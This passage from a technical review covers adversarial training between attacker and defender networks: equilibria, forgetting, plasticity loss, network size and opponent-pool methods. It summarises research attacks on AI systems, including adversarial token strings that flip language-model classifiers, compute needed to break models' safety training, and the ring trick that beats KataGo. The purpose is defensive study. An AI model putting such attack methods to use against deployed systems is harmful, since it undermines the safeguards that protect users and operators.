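So far, "stable" has meant that no better reply exists. In practice, training stops when neither side finds one. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a definition. A resource-bounded best response is the best reply a player can compute. In a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, each side tries once to compute such a reply to the other's policy, and neither finds an improvement.

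This kind of stability can be misleading, as in the four-door example. Suppose the attacker's training never tries door 4, so the attacker uses doors 1, 2 and 3 equally often and the defender guards those three equally often. The defender stops a third of the attacks and can't do better against this attacker. The attacker can't do better with those three doors either. The pair is a resource-bounded equilibrium, yet an attacker that always used door 4 would get in every time.

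The defender's stop rate of one third is higher than the value of the game, 0.25, which is the most that a perfect defender could guarantee. A score above that value suggests that the attacker is not playing optimally, but the designer of a realistic defender doesn't know the value and so can't recognise this.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that a resource-bounded equilibrium is close to a real one if both sides can search well enough. Let u_D be the defender's payoff, and let D̂ be the reply that the defender computes to attacker A. Then

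$$u_D(D,A)\;\ge\;u_D(\hat D,A)\;\ge\;\max_{D'}u_D(D',A)-\varepsilon$$

The left-hand inequality follows from the definition, since the computed reply brings no improvement. The right-hand one holds if the defender's search always comes within ε of the best reply. The same reasoning applies to the attacker, so neither side could gain more than ε. This conclusion fails if the attacker's search is poor, as with door 4.

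A small network is only one possible reason for a poor search. Gradient steps can also get stuck, or training can end too soon. In the experiment by Gleave and colleagues, the runner's original blocker evidently searched poorly because of where its search started.

Oliehoek and colleagues tested how network size matters for data generators and the detectors they train against, which try to spot fake data. The data were points in a plane, grouped into nine randomly placed clusters. The researchers compared ordinary training, which produces one generator and one detector, with a method that builds a mixture of very small networks on each side. In the example they show, the ordinary pair had 7,653 parameters and the mixtures had 1,463 in total.

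They then froze the mixtures and the ordinary pairs and trained new opponents against them. The mixtures became less exploitable as they grew, and their measured exploitability was close to zero even against large opponents. The ordinary pairs remained very exploitable even with more parameters, and small opponents could exploit them.

These networks generated points and didn't control anything, so the result may not carry over to robots or network defenders. Still, the larger single network was more exploitable than a mixture about a fifth its size, which is evidence against the idea that weaknesses come mainly from a lack of parameters. Oliehoek and colleagues suggest that the larger network got stuck because gradient training allows only small changes of strategy, and they warn that more computing resources alone may not fix this.

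A resource-bounded equilibrium may not last once the defender is deployed, because the attacker's bounds can change while the defender's stay the same. The next attacker may have a larger network, a different learning method or more time. A re-attack test that reuses the original attacker's network size and training method could overlook door 4 again, so it makes sense to vary both.

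## Forgetting old opponents and losing the ability to learn

Even if a defender's network has room for a good policy, training can erase the parts that its current opponent doesn't test. According to the second half of premise 3, small networks relearn forgotten opponents less well. This claim combines two failures. Interference occurs when weight changes that help against a new opponent undo what worked against an old one, and researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Loss of plasticity occurs when long training leaves the network less able to learn from any new data. A defender that suffers only from interference can relearn an old opponent about as fast as it did the first time, while loss of plasticity makes relearning slower.

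### How one attacker's lessons overwrite another's

Suppose the defender in the two-server game sees two readings. A direct attacker causes failed logins on the database and then breaks into it, so the defender sees (1, 0). A feinting attacker causes the same failed logins as a distraction and breaks into the web server. This leaves a faint trace in the second reading, so the defender sees (1, 0.5). The two observations are similar but require opposite actions.

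In a simplified version of the network, two hidden units each pass on one reading, and training changes only the two output weights. The network protects the database with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the sum of each reading times its weight. Each policy-gradient update changes the weights in proportion to the readings, so games against the direct attacker move the weights along (1, 0), and games against the feinting attacker move them along (1, 0.5).

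| Output weights | Right choice against the direct attacker | Right choice against the feinting attacker |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), after training against the direct attacker | 88% | 12% |
| (−1.2, −1.6), after further training against the feinting attacker | 23% | 88% |
| (2, −8), never reached | 88% | 88% |

The last row shows that this network has enough capacity to handle both attackers. Training doesn't find a policy that does so because games against the feinting attacker contain no information about the direct one.

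Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, give the general rule for one gradient step. Written for rewards and a small step of size η against attacker 2, it says that the reward against attacker 1 changes by

$$\Delta J_1\;\approx\;\eta\;\nabla J_1\cdot\nabla J_2$$

A step that improves the policy against the new attacker does no harm against the old one if the gradients for the two attackers are at right angles, but makes it worse against the old one if they point in roughly opposite directions.

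In the example, 80% of each change in z for the feinting attacker carries over to the direct attacker. Duplicating both hidden units would double the network's width without changing this figure. A unit that responds more strongly to the second reading would help. If it output 2 instead of 0.5, only 20% would carry over, and the defender would still protect the database 77% of the time against the direct attacker. A wide network may be more likely to contain such a unit, but it isn't guaranteed to.

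### Forgetting in self-play

The best direct evidence comes from *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019), in which simulated ant robots learned to wrestle using policy networks with two layers of 64 units. During training, each policy played only against the latest version of itself. Afterward, the final policy played against versions saved during training.

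PPO variants with a weak penalty on changing the policy lost to a significant portion of their past selves, and results for the most common variant of PPO fluctuated widely. A stronger penalty largely prevented forgetting, but the resulting wrestlers were worse at every stage than those trained with the researchers' own method. That method adds seven networks during training that record the policy at different speeds and pull it back towards its earlier behaviour. Its final policies beat almost all their earlier versions.

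The policy network was the same size in every case, so the training method determined whether it forgot old opponents. Kaplanis and colleagues didn't try other network sizes in the wrestling game. Their test also can't fully separate forgetting from non-transitivity, because a policy might lose to an old version whose style happens to counter its own.

Hernandez and colleagues describe the circling of their rock-paper-scissors agents, which also faced a learning opponent, as cyclic catastrophic forgetting. *ShuttleArena* (2026) gives a weaker hint. Its simulated badminton players trained mostly against recent versions of themselves, and their results levelled off after about 3 million steps. This is consistent with overfitting to a narrow style of play but could have other causes.

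### Do wider networks forget less?

To compare network sizes, we have to leave self-play for image recognition, where the experimenter switches the task. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained plain layered networks to recognise handwritten digits, first upright and then rotated by 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees. The networks saw each rotation for five passes through the data and never returned to it. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its accuracy at the end, in percentage points:

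| Units per layer | Parameters | Accuracy right after each task | Forgetting | Final average accuracy | Accuracy if trained on all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27,000 | 95.5% | 36.9 | 65.9% | 91.2% |
| 128 | 118,000 | 96.0% | 31.5 | 70.8% | 93.4% |
| 512 | 670,000 | 96.4% | 29.6 | 72.6% | 94.1% |
| 2,048 | 5.8 million | 96.6% | 26.7 | 75.2% | 94.0% |

(The parameter counts are approximate and assume two hidden layers, 784 pixels and ten outputs.)

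The networks in the first two rows are the size of small policy networks, but they classify images instead of choosing actions. They forget more than the larger networks, which supports premise 3. But making the network about 220 times larger removed only 28% of the forgetting, and more than half of that reduction came from going from 32 units to 128. The smallest network reached 91.2% accuracy when trained on all five rotations together and 65.9% when trained on them one after another, so most of its lost accuracy came from sequential training rather than a lack of capacity.

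Convolutional networks showed a similar pattern. Making them eight times wider reduced forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points over a sequence of 20 tasks. Adding layers instead didn't help and sometimes made forgetting worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular in wider networks, as the rule above would require.

Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, extended the comparison to 65,536 units per layer and found that extra width helped less and less. Their theory bounds forgetting by a quantity proportional to W^(−β), where W is the width and β depends on the data. They estimated β at 0.311 for rotated digits and 0.12 for pictures of clothing. With those values, going from 64 units to 512 would lower the bound by 48% for the digits and 22% for the clothing. Diminishing returns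 make it harder to cure forgetting with an enormous network, but a drone designer choosing between 64 and 512 units is still in the range where width helps most.

Other experiments found little or no benefit from wider networks. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) varied the width of three kinds of convolutional network and found almost no change in forgetting, even though the wider ones performed better on each task. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that training to high accuracy increases forgetting, and that practical networks aren't wide enough for the theory that predicts less forgetting to apply. Training length may partly explain the disagreement, because the networks in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* trained for 30 passes per task instead of five. A defender that trains until it has mastered its current attacker is probably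 closer to the longer schedule.

The feinting attacker reverses the correct action, but the digit experiments don't measure conflicts of that kind, because a rotated 4 is still a 4. Such conflicts could make interference worse at every network width.

### Networks that stop learning

*AltNet* (2025) defines loss of plasticity as a network's inability to improve with further training as effectively as a newly initialised network would.

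One symptom is the dormant neuron, a hidden unit that has almost stopped responding. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give unit i in a layer of H units the score

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

where h_i(x) is the unit's output for input x. The unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold, which can be zero. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every observation passes no gradient back to its incoming weights, so those weights stop changing and the unit usually stays dormant.

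Sokar and colleagues found that dormant neurons accumulated while single agents learned Atari video games. They then trained an image classifier and periodically reshuffled the labels. The number of dormant neurons jumped at each reshuffle but fell when the labels stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded games still produced dormant neurons, which suggests that changing targets matter more than changing inputs. In reinforcement learning, the targets change because the agent learns partly from its own estimates of future reward. A network with many dormant neurons was also worse than a fresh one at learning to imitate a good player.

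A learning attacker could have a similar effect. When it switches from direct attacks to feints, the same failed logins require a different action and predict a different reward, much as if their labels had changed. But an attacker usually changes gradually and for a reason, whereas the labels were reshuffled arbitrarily. The cause of plasticity loss is also disputed. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, calls changing data the most likely cause but says the mechanism is unclear.

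In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks with three hidden layers of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units each on a series of 150 digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a new way. The smaller networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some. A network with 100 units per layer has about 100,000 parameters, so this is evidence about small networks, though again the experimenter, not a learning opponent, changed the tasks.

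In a longer series with 2,000 units per layer, up to a quarter of the units died. If the company's defender lost a quarter of each hidden layer, it would have 48 working units per layer and 3,748 useful parameters out of 6,020. The 512-unit version would still have 384 per layer. The same rate of loss could do more damage to a small network if the task needs those units.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, using a policy network with two layers of 256 units (just under 100,000 parameters with a hundred inputs). They changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, and after the first change the ant did progressively worse. Its performance also collapsed when the friction stayed constant. Its reward rose for about 3 million steps, but after 20 million it failed in every episode. They attribute this to the ant forgetting how to walk and then being unable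 to relearn it.

The same network kept improving when its least useful units were occasionally reset to random values and a small penalty was added on large weights, so small size doesn't make the collapse inevitable. Self-play results are also somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI's simulated robots had small networks and still played well against normal opponents after hundreds of millions of steps.

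### More parameters can also hurt

Larger networks don't always stay more plastic in reinforcement learning. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that as ordinary, fully connected networks grew, more neurons in the critic went dormant and gradients collapsed. These problems were largely absent in large networks with most of their connections removed. The result concerns single agents and mainly the critic, which doesn't run on the deployed device.

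In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random noise to the observations and actions of single agents in three control tasks. The noise could speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks but help the network stay plastic in easier ones. An attacker that mixes its strategies also makes the defender's data noisier, so it might help or harm the defender's plasticity, depending on the task.

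Research with several learning agents has concentrated on teams. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Value Factorization* (Qin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that dormant neurons accumulate in the mixing network, which combines each team member's estimates of future reward. *Stagnant Neuron* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines a related fault, in which units have large weights but receive only tiny updates. In that study, teams learned a series of tasks and then returned to the first one. Given the same training time, they did worse on it than a team starting from random weights. The same could happen to a defender when an old attacker returns, but the experimenters switched the tasks on a fixed schedule, and a lone defender has no mixing network.

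None of these experiments varied the size of a network while its opponent was learning. Kaplanis and colleagues used a learning opponent but only one network size, while Mirzadeh's and Dohare's groups compared sizes without an opponent. The claim that small defenders forget more, or relearn less well, in adversarial self-play is therefore an analogy. It is reasonable for forgetting, where small networks did worse in at least one careful comparison, and weaker for plasticity, where the results on size conflict.

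### When retraining is cheap

Forgetting matters less if a designer can retrain the defender whenever it fails. Retraining a large language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, but Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker in about eight hours. A new defender of similar size might take little longer, and starting from random weights fully restores the ability to learn. The designer can keep the old defender running until the new one is ready.

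A fresh start also erases everything the old defender learned, so the designer has to keep the old attackers and train against them again. Training only against the newest attacker would repeat the mistake that made the repaired runner forget its normal opponent. Saving 200 attackers the size of the company's defender would take about 5 megabytes, which is easy to store in a data centre.

Using a small network may also save less retraining time than its size suggests, because simulating the games can take longer than updating the weights, and a smaller network doesn't speed up the simulator. Someone also has to notice that the defender has forgotten something, and its score against the current attacker won't show this. Retraining isn't always possible once a defender is deployed.

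## Whether larger networks resist better

A designer who can't retrain a defender after installation might give it a larger network from the start. Premise 4 predicts that this would lower the risk. A fair test compares networks of different sizes with the same inputs, training time and variety of opponents, since a difference in any of these could be mistaken for an effect of size.

### Robots whose networks grow

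Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, argue that a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity in an arms race. Suppose a robot has learned to dodge left. When its opponent starts to block that side, the robot's connections change so that it dodges right, and it can no longer dodge left when the opponent switches sides again. A network that can add a connection might learn the new dodge and keep the old one, so in this account extra capacity prevents new learning from interfering with old skills.

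The experiment was a duel between two simulated robots. Driving uses energy and food restores it. When the robots collide, the one with more energy wins. Each robot has five sensors for food, five for its opponent, one for walls and one for the difference in energy. The networks start with no hidden units and 39 connections, and random mutations occasionally add a unit or a connection. Each network competes mainly with others of similar structure, which gives a new unit time to become useful. Two populations of 256 networks evolved for 500 generations, and every network played against four current champions of the other population and eight past ones.

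In other runs, the structure stayed fixed or could only shrink. To compare the methods, Stanley and Miikkulainen ranked the champions of each growing run, admitting a new champion only if it beat every earlier member of the ranking over 288 games. A network's score is how far up these rankings it could still win, averaged over all the growing runs:

| Network | Connections | Runs | Average score |
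|---|---|---|---|
| Grows from no hidden units | 39 at the start, 202 in the best network | 13 | 91.4% |
| Fixed, with the wiring of the best grown network | 202 | 5 | 82.4% |
| Fixed, 5 hidden units | 144 | 7 | 80.3% |
| Shrinks from 12 hidden units | 339 at the start | 5 | 57.3% |
| Fixed, 10 hidden units | 263 | 3 | 40.4% |

Networks did better when they could grow during a run, but large size alone did not help. The fixed network with 263 connections scored half as much as the one with 144. The top-ranked networks in the growing runs ended with almost six hidden units on average, about as many as the better of the two fully connected designs, so their advantage over it came mostly from having grown to that size. For example, one network gained a hidden unit in generation 267 that let the robot switch to an all-out attack without disturbing its older habit of resting while its opponent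 wasted energy.

Stanley and Miikkulainen attribute the poor result of the large fixed networks to the difficulty of searching for many weights at once. This difficulty affects evolution by random mutation more than gradient training, so reinforcement learning might not show the same drop. They also settled on five hidden units after considerable experimentation, but chose ten to match the best grown network. The inputs and the number of generations were the same throughout, but each network evolved against others of its own kind, so a poor design also faced poor opponents. The final comparison was a form of cross-play, and they did not evolve new opponents against the frozen champions.

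### Wider networks in poker

Poker gives the clearest evidence that size helps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) trained agents with two networks each to play Leduc poker. One network learns a best response to the opponents' past behaviour. The other learns to imitate all the best responses the agent has played so far, so it approximates the agent's average policy. As in matching pennies, that average can approach an equilibrium even if the latest best response keeps changing.

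The method was tuned for networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units, 30 inputs and three actions, or about 2,200 parameters each. The experiment was then repeated with other network sizes and all other settings unchanged. Exploitability fell steadily as the networks got larger. The settings might have suited some sizes better than others, but the inputs and the game were identical.

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) reports a similar result for a much larger game, a two-player version of Texas hold'em that ends after the second round of betting. The game has more than a billion distinct decision situations, and the standard network has 98,948 parameters. The network estimates regret, which is how much more a player would have won in past hands by choosing a different action. The player then favours the actions with the highest regret. Widening the hidden layers lowered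 the final exploitability, but only up to a certain width.

Network capacity should matter in poker, because the right mixture of actions depends on the cards and on the betting so far. Even so, the training procedure had a large effect on networks of the same size. The method trains a new network from random weights in every round, using a memory of all earlier rounds. Continuing to train the same network instead made final exploitability about 50% higher. When the memory held only recent data, exploitability began to rise again once the memory was full.

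The two poker experiments come closest to varying only width, but both players' networks changed size together, so the benefit of a larger defender is mixed with the effect of a larger opponent. Both methods also learn from long records of past play, which ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't keep. A direct test of premise 4 would train attackers and defenders by policy gradients, change only the width of the defender's policy network, and then run a re-attack test on every defender. None of the experiments on poker, robots, language models or Go does this.

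### Why adversarial training may need extra capacity

The idea that robustness requires a bigger network appeared earlier in image recognition. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures, which they altered slightly at every training step to cause as many mistakes as possible. Larger networks performed better under this training. Small networks that could recognise ordinary handwritten digits failed, and some ended up giving every picture the same label.

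Their explanation is geometric. Suppose the company's defender classifies servers by two readings. Two safe servers have the readings (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a server under attack has (2, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the attacked server from the safe ones, so a linear classifier is enough. Now let the attacker shift each reading by up to 0.6 in either direction. Each point becomes a square with sides of 1.2. The three squares don't overlap, so a classifier can still be always right. But the squares around the safe servers reach up to 0.6, and the attacked server's square, which lies between them, reaches down to 0.4, so no straight line can separate them. The classifier needs hidden units to produce a boundary that bends.

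A defender in a game faces a somewhat different problem because its attacker isn't limited to small shifts. Gleave and colleagues' blocker, for example, contorted its body into positions that normal opponents never took. Later work on images also qualified the result. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which wider and deeper image classifiers were more robust, and two that conclude scale alone isn't a full solution.

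### Language models of many sizes

Howe and colleagues compared language models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models classified texts, for example as spam or not spam. An attack searches for a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the model change a correct answer when added to the text.

Without special training, larger models did not reliably resist attacks better. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no visible difference. The models in one family, Pythia, were all trained on the same text, so differences in training data can't explain these results.

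The researchers then trained the models against the attack. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attempts, successful or not, to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled attacks and ordinary texts. The attack's success rate eventually fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total. They kept any advantage they had at the start but did not extend it.

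Larger models did better when the attack changed in a limited way. After training against strings at the end of the text, they resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through it, while the smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Training against a weak attack that tries random tokens helped the small models more than larger ones, lowering the strong attack's success rate against the small models from above 95% to below 75%.

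Howe and colleagues also asked which side benefits more from extra computation. Let C_D be the computation spent on training the defender against attacks, and C_A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On the spam task, their results follow roughly

$$C_A\;\propto\;C_D^{\,k},\qquad k<1$$

for every model size. With k = 0.5, to take a made-up value, a defender that spends four times as much forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides double their spending, the attacker pulls ahead. Larger models shift the whole curve in the defender's favour, so the defender might eventually have the advantage if that trend continues. It didn't at any size that the researchers tested.

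Part of this shift occurs because an attacker has to run the model at every step of its search, and a larger model takes more computation to run. The same problem affects *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compared versions of one language model with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Breaking through the safety training of the larger models took 20 times as much computation with one attack and 2.8 times as much with another, but the attacks succeeded about equally often. A model with 14 times the parameters needs roughly 14 times as many calculations per run. If the study measured computation by the number of calculations, most of the 20-fold increase could come from running a larger model. This effect hardly protects a small policy network, which takes little computation to run.

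The smallest of these language models is about 27 times the size of the company defender's wider version, and none of them plays a game. The attacker in these studies is a search procedure that starts again for each text, so it doesn't develop patterns of attack that the model could adapt to. The studies are therefore better evidence about how much effort it takes to find weaknesses than about co-adaptation.

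### A Go program with tens of millions of parameters

The main evidence against premise 4 comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo is an open-source program that learned by self-play and beats the best human players. It combines a neural network with a search that examines possible continuations before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a version of KataGo that has 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels. If each block has the usual two 3 × 3 convolutions, the network has about 47 million parameters, 170 times as many as the company's wider defender. The researchers froze KataGo and trained an attacker against it, starting from random weights. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights.

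Their attacker won 97% of games against KataGo when the program searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play far better than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, which then counts the same empty points several times and rates the group as safe. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

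Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Exploiting the simulated robots of Gleave and colleagues took far less computation, but network size may not be the reason. KataGo also plays a different game, uses search and reached a far higher standard, and an attacker can influence many more of its inputs through the board.

KataGo's later training allows a more direct comparison of sizes. From December 2022, about 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. Three network designs trained on the same games, with very roughly 27, 47 and 111 million parameters in their main convolutions. All three became more resistant to the original attacker at about the same rate for a given amount of data, so a fourfold difference in size had no obvious effect. However, the designs differ in more than size,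 and even the smallest is far larger than a flight controller's network.

After half a year of this training, the original attacker won only 6% of games against the largest design without search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days. Using a slightly different version of the ring trick, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Progress was much slower than it had been against the original program, and they guess from the trend that a 90% win rate would take about 10,000 processor-days. The attacker had also become fitted to its new victim, and its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

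### Three attempts to repair the Go program

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold. They attacked a version of KataGo from December 2023, after a full year of training on ring positions. They also trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, and built a Go program with a different kind of network. New attackers beat all three:

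| Defender | New attacker wins | Positions the defender examines per move | Attacker's training as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 | Under 5% |
| The same | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 | (not given) |

The attacker in the first row exploits a rule against repeating earlier positions rather than using the ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where KataGo can't capture one in return.

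The nine-round experiment resembles the repair of the runner that fell over, but on a much larger scale. The final defender could beat every attacker it had trained against but still lost to a new one. Longer search helped the defender. The attacker that won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. A controller with 1.5 milliseconds per decision doesn't have time for that much search.

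The vision transformer was a test of a different explanation, that KataGo might judge long rings badly because its layers combine information from neighbouring points on the board. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but it was also vulnerable to the ring trick. It lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely common cause, since a program that always plays an opponent with its own strengths and habits may never explore such positions. That would be an example of premise 1 in a very large network. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

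None of these experiments attacked a small Go network in the same way, so they can't show that small networks would be just as safe. But the experiments do show that a new attacker trained with little compute can beat a defender that has tens of millions of parameters, plays at a superhuman level and was deliberately trained against attacks.

### The case for simple policies

Some researchers would expect a small network to be safer. In 2018, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht trained linear policies, which have no hidden layers, to control simulated walking robots, and these did about as well as neural networks. A linear version of the company's defender would have 24 × 4 + 4 = 100 parameters, which would give it little capacity to overfit to one attacker.

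A few results hint that simpler defenders can be harder to exploit. The smaller of the two fully connected designs did better in the robot duel, and the small mixtures of Oliehoek and colleagues were less exploitable than a larger single network. In Go, the attacker trained by Wang and colleagues became better at trapping strong versions of KataGo partway through its training, but worse at trapping an early, weaker one. The researchers think the weaker version didn't see the trap either. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save its stones. Because it differed from the later versions in how long it had trained, this isn't evidence about network size, but it does show that crude caution can help against a specialised attacker.

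Walking robots have no opponent, and doing well at walking is no test of resistance to attack. A linear policy also has a weakness of its own, because its response keeps growing as a reading grows. Suppose the defender chooses between two servers, and the odds of protecting server 1 rather than server 2 are

$$e^{\,0.5\,(f_1-f_2)}$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of failed logins. A break-in at server 2 that causes four failed logins leads the defender to protect that server 88% of the time. If the attacker also fakes 20 failed logins at server 1, the defender protects server 2 only about 0.03% of the time. Ignoring every failed login after the fourth would raise this to 50%.

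A linear policy can't ignore failed logins after the fourth, but a network can if it has one ReLU unit per server that switches on after the fourth and cancels the rest. With the two servers in this example, two hidden units are enough to remove most of the damage, and more would add nothing. Training would produce those two units only if some attacker had tried flooding the logs.

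## Training methods that limit co-adaptation

The way training picks opponents determines whether a defender ever practises against an attacker that floods the logs. In plain self-play, the defender always faces the newest attacker, so it stops practising against log flooding as soon as that attacker switches tactics. Most remedies change which opponents a policy meets, though one changes how fast the two sides learn.

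### Opponent pools and fictitious self-play

An opponent pool is a set of copies of each side's policy, saved at regular intervals during training. For each batch of games, the defender plays a randomly chosen saved attacker with probability ρ, and the newest attacker otherwise. The attacker's opponents are chosen in the same way. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, use this rule to train simulated propaganda accounts against detectors that try to catch them. They argue that without the pool, each side can overfit to an opponent that keeps changing and forget how to handle strategies that the opponent no longer plays.

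The detector's designers save recordings of the old accounts' games instead of the accounts themselves. The recordings stay valid because the detector only watches an account until it reaches a decision, so it doesn't affect the games it watches. The company's defender changes what the attacker can do next, so its designer has to save the attackers themselves.

A large pool gives the defender little practice against each attacker. If ρ is one half and the pool holds 200 attackers, each appears in about five of every 2,000 games, and weak attackers from the first hours of training appear as often as dangerous ones. The pool also contains only attackers from the defender's own run, so if none of them attacked the fourth server, replaying them won't teach the defender to protect it. Using a pool also didn't stop the oscillation in Hammar and Stadler's intrusion game.

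The defender can even overfit to the pool. Suppose half of the saved attackers in the two-server game always hit the database, the other half always hit the web server, and the defender can't tell which kind it is facing. Protecting the database loses 0.5 per game on average, and protecting the web server loses 1.5. The best response to this pool is therefore to protect the database every time, which has an exploitability of 0.25.

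Fictitious self-play corrects such proportions during training. Each side repeatedly learns a best response to the average of the other side's past play. In the two-server game, the attacker hits the database whenever the defender has protected it in less than three quarters of past games. The defender protects the database whenever the attacker has hit it in more than a quarter of them. These responses push the two averages towards three quarters and one quarter, the equilibrium proportions.

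The newest response is still a single predictable strategy, so the designer has to deploy the average of the responses so far. That means either storing many old policies or training a second network to imitate them, as Heinrich and Silver did for poker. The second option suits a small device better, but one small network then has to reproduce the behaviour of many policies.

### Playing hard opponents more often

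Prioritised sampling gives more games to the opponents that currently cause the most trouble. Tian and Rizoiu choose attacker k with probability

$$p_k=\frac{e^{\lambda M_k}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda M_j}}$$

where M_k is the share of games in which attacker k currently gets past the defender, and λ sets how strongly to favour the hard ones. With λ = 0, all attackers get equal shares. Take three attackers that succeed in 10%, 20% and 60% of games. With λ = 5, they get 7%, 11% and 82% of the practice. Once the defender has cut the third attacker's success to 20%, that attacker's share drops to 38%.

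This concentrates a small network's training where it fails most. But an attacker that always wins would get the largest share of training, even if the defender learns nothing from losing every game. A weight of M_k(1 − M_k) avoids this because it is zero for attackers that always win or always lose and highest for those that win half the time. If a game has only two outcomes, this weight is also the variance of the result. *AgentSafeEvo* takes much the same approach by favouring tasks on which the defending agent's scores vary.

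An opponent's difficulty can also depend on the environment. An attacker may be harmless on a fully patched network but dangerous when the web server runs old software. MAESTRO, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), keeps a list for each opponent of the environments where the learner falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. It then picks the opponent and environment as a pair.

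Tian and Rizoiu combine a pool with prioritised sampling. Their simulated accounts choose the emotion, type and timing of each post. The accounts start in one of three ways: as copies of real propaganda accounts, with extra training to attract engagement, or with extra training to evade a fixed detector. They then learn to evade detection, to attract engagement, or both, which gives nine games. In these games, the accounts and the detector take turns learning by PPO. In a tenth game, the accounts are copies that don't learn, and only the detector does.

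Afterwards, every group of accounts plays against every detector. This cross-play ranks the groups by how often they escape detection. A new detector then trains on the easiest group first. The next group joins when the detector makes few enough mistakes or has trained long enough on the current groups. The formula above divides the training among the groups that have joined.

| Detector's training | Share of adaptive accounts missed | False alarms |
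|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 43% | 12% |
| Against one kind of account (pre-trained to evade) | 29% | 13% |
| Against all ten groups, in random order | 22% | 11% |
| Against all ten groups, from easy to hard | 15% | 10% |

They also ran a re-attack test, training new accounts for 100 PPO iterations against each frozen detector. The last detector in the table missed 18% to 23% of these accounts, depending on their starting point, and had the lowest miss rate for each starting point. The new accounts began from the same three starting points as the old ones, so they may not have found completely different ways to evade detection. The accounts and detectors both use sequence models that take in text as well as behaviour, presumably with far more parameters than a small policy network.

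### Policy-space response oracles

Instead of weighting opponents one by one, PSRO (policy-space response oracles) works out a whole mixture from a table of results. The version that Lanctot and colleagues introduced goes like this:

1. Start with one policy on each side, such as a player that moves at random.
2. Play every attacker against every defender and record the average results in a table.
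3. Treat the table as a small game in which choosing a policy is a single move, and compute a mixture of policies for each side.
4. Train a new policy for each side by reinforcement learning. For every game, draw one opponent from the other side's mixture and keep it for the whole game.
5. Add the new policies to the table, play the missing games, and return to step 3.

In the two-server game, the attacker starts with only the option of attacking the database, and the defender with only the option of protecting it. The attacker's best response is to attack the web server, so it adds that option. The new mixture of attackers always hits the web server, so the defender adds the option of protecting it. The table now contains both options for each side, and solving it gives the equilibrium after two rounds.

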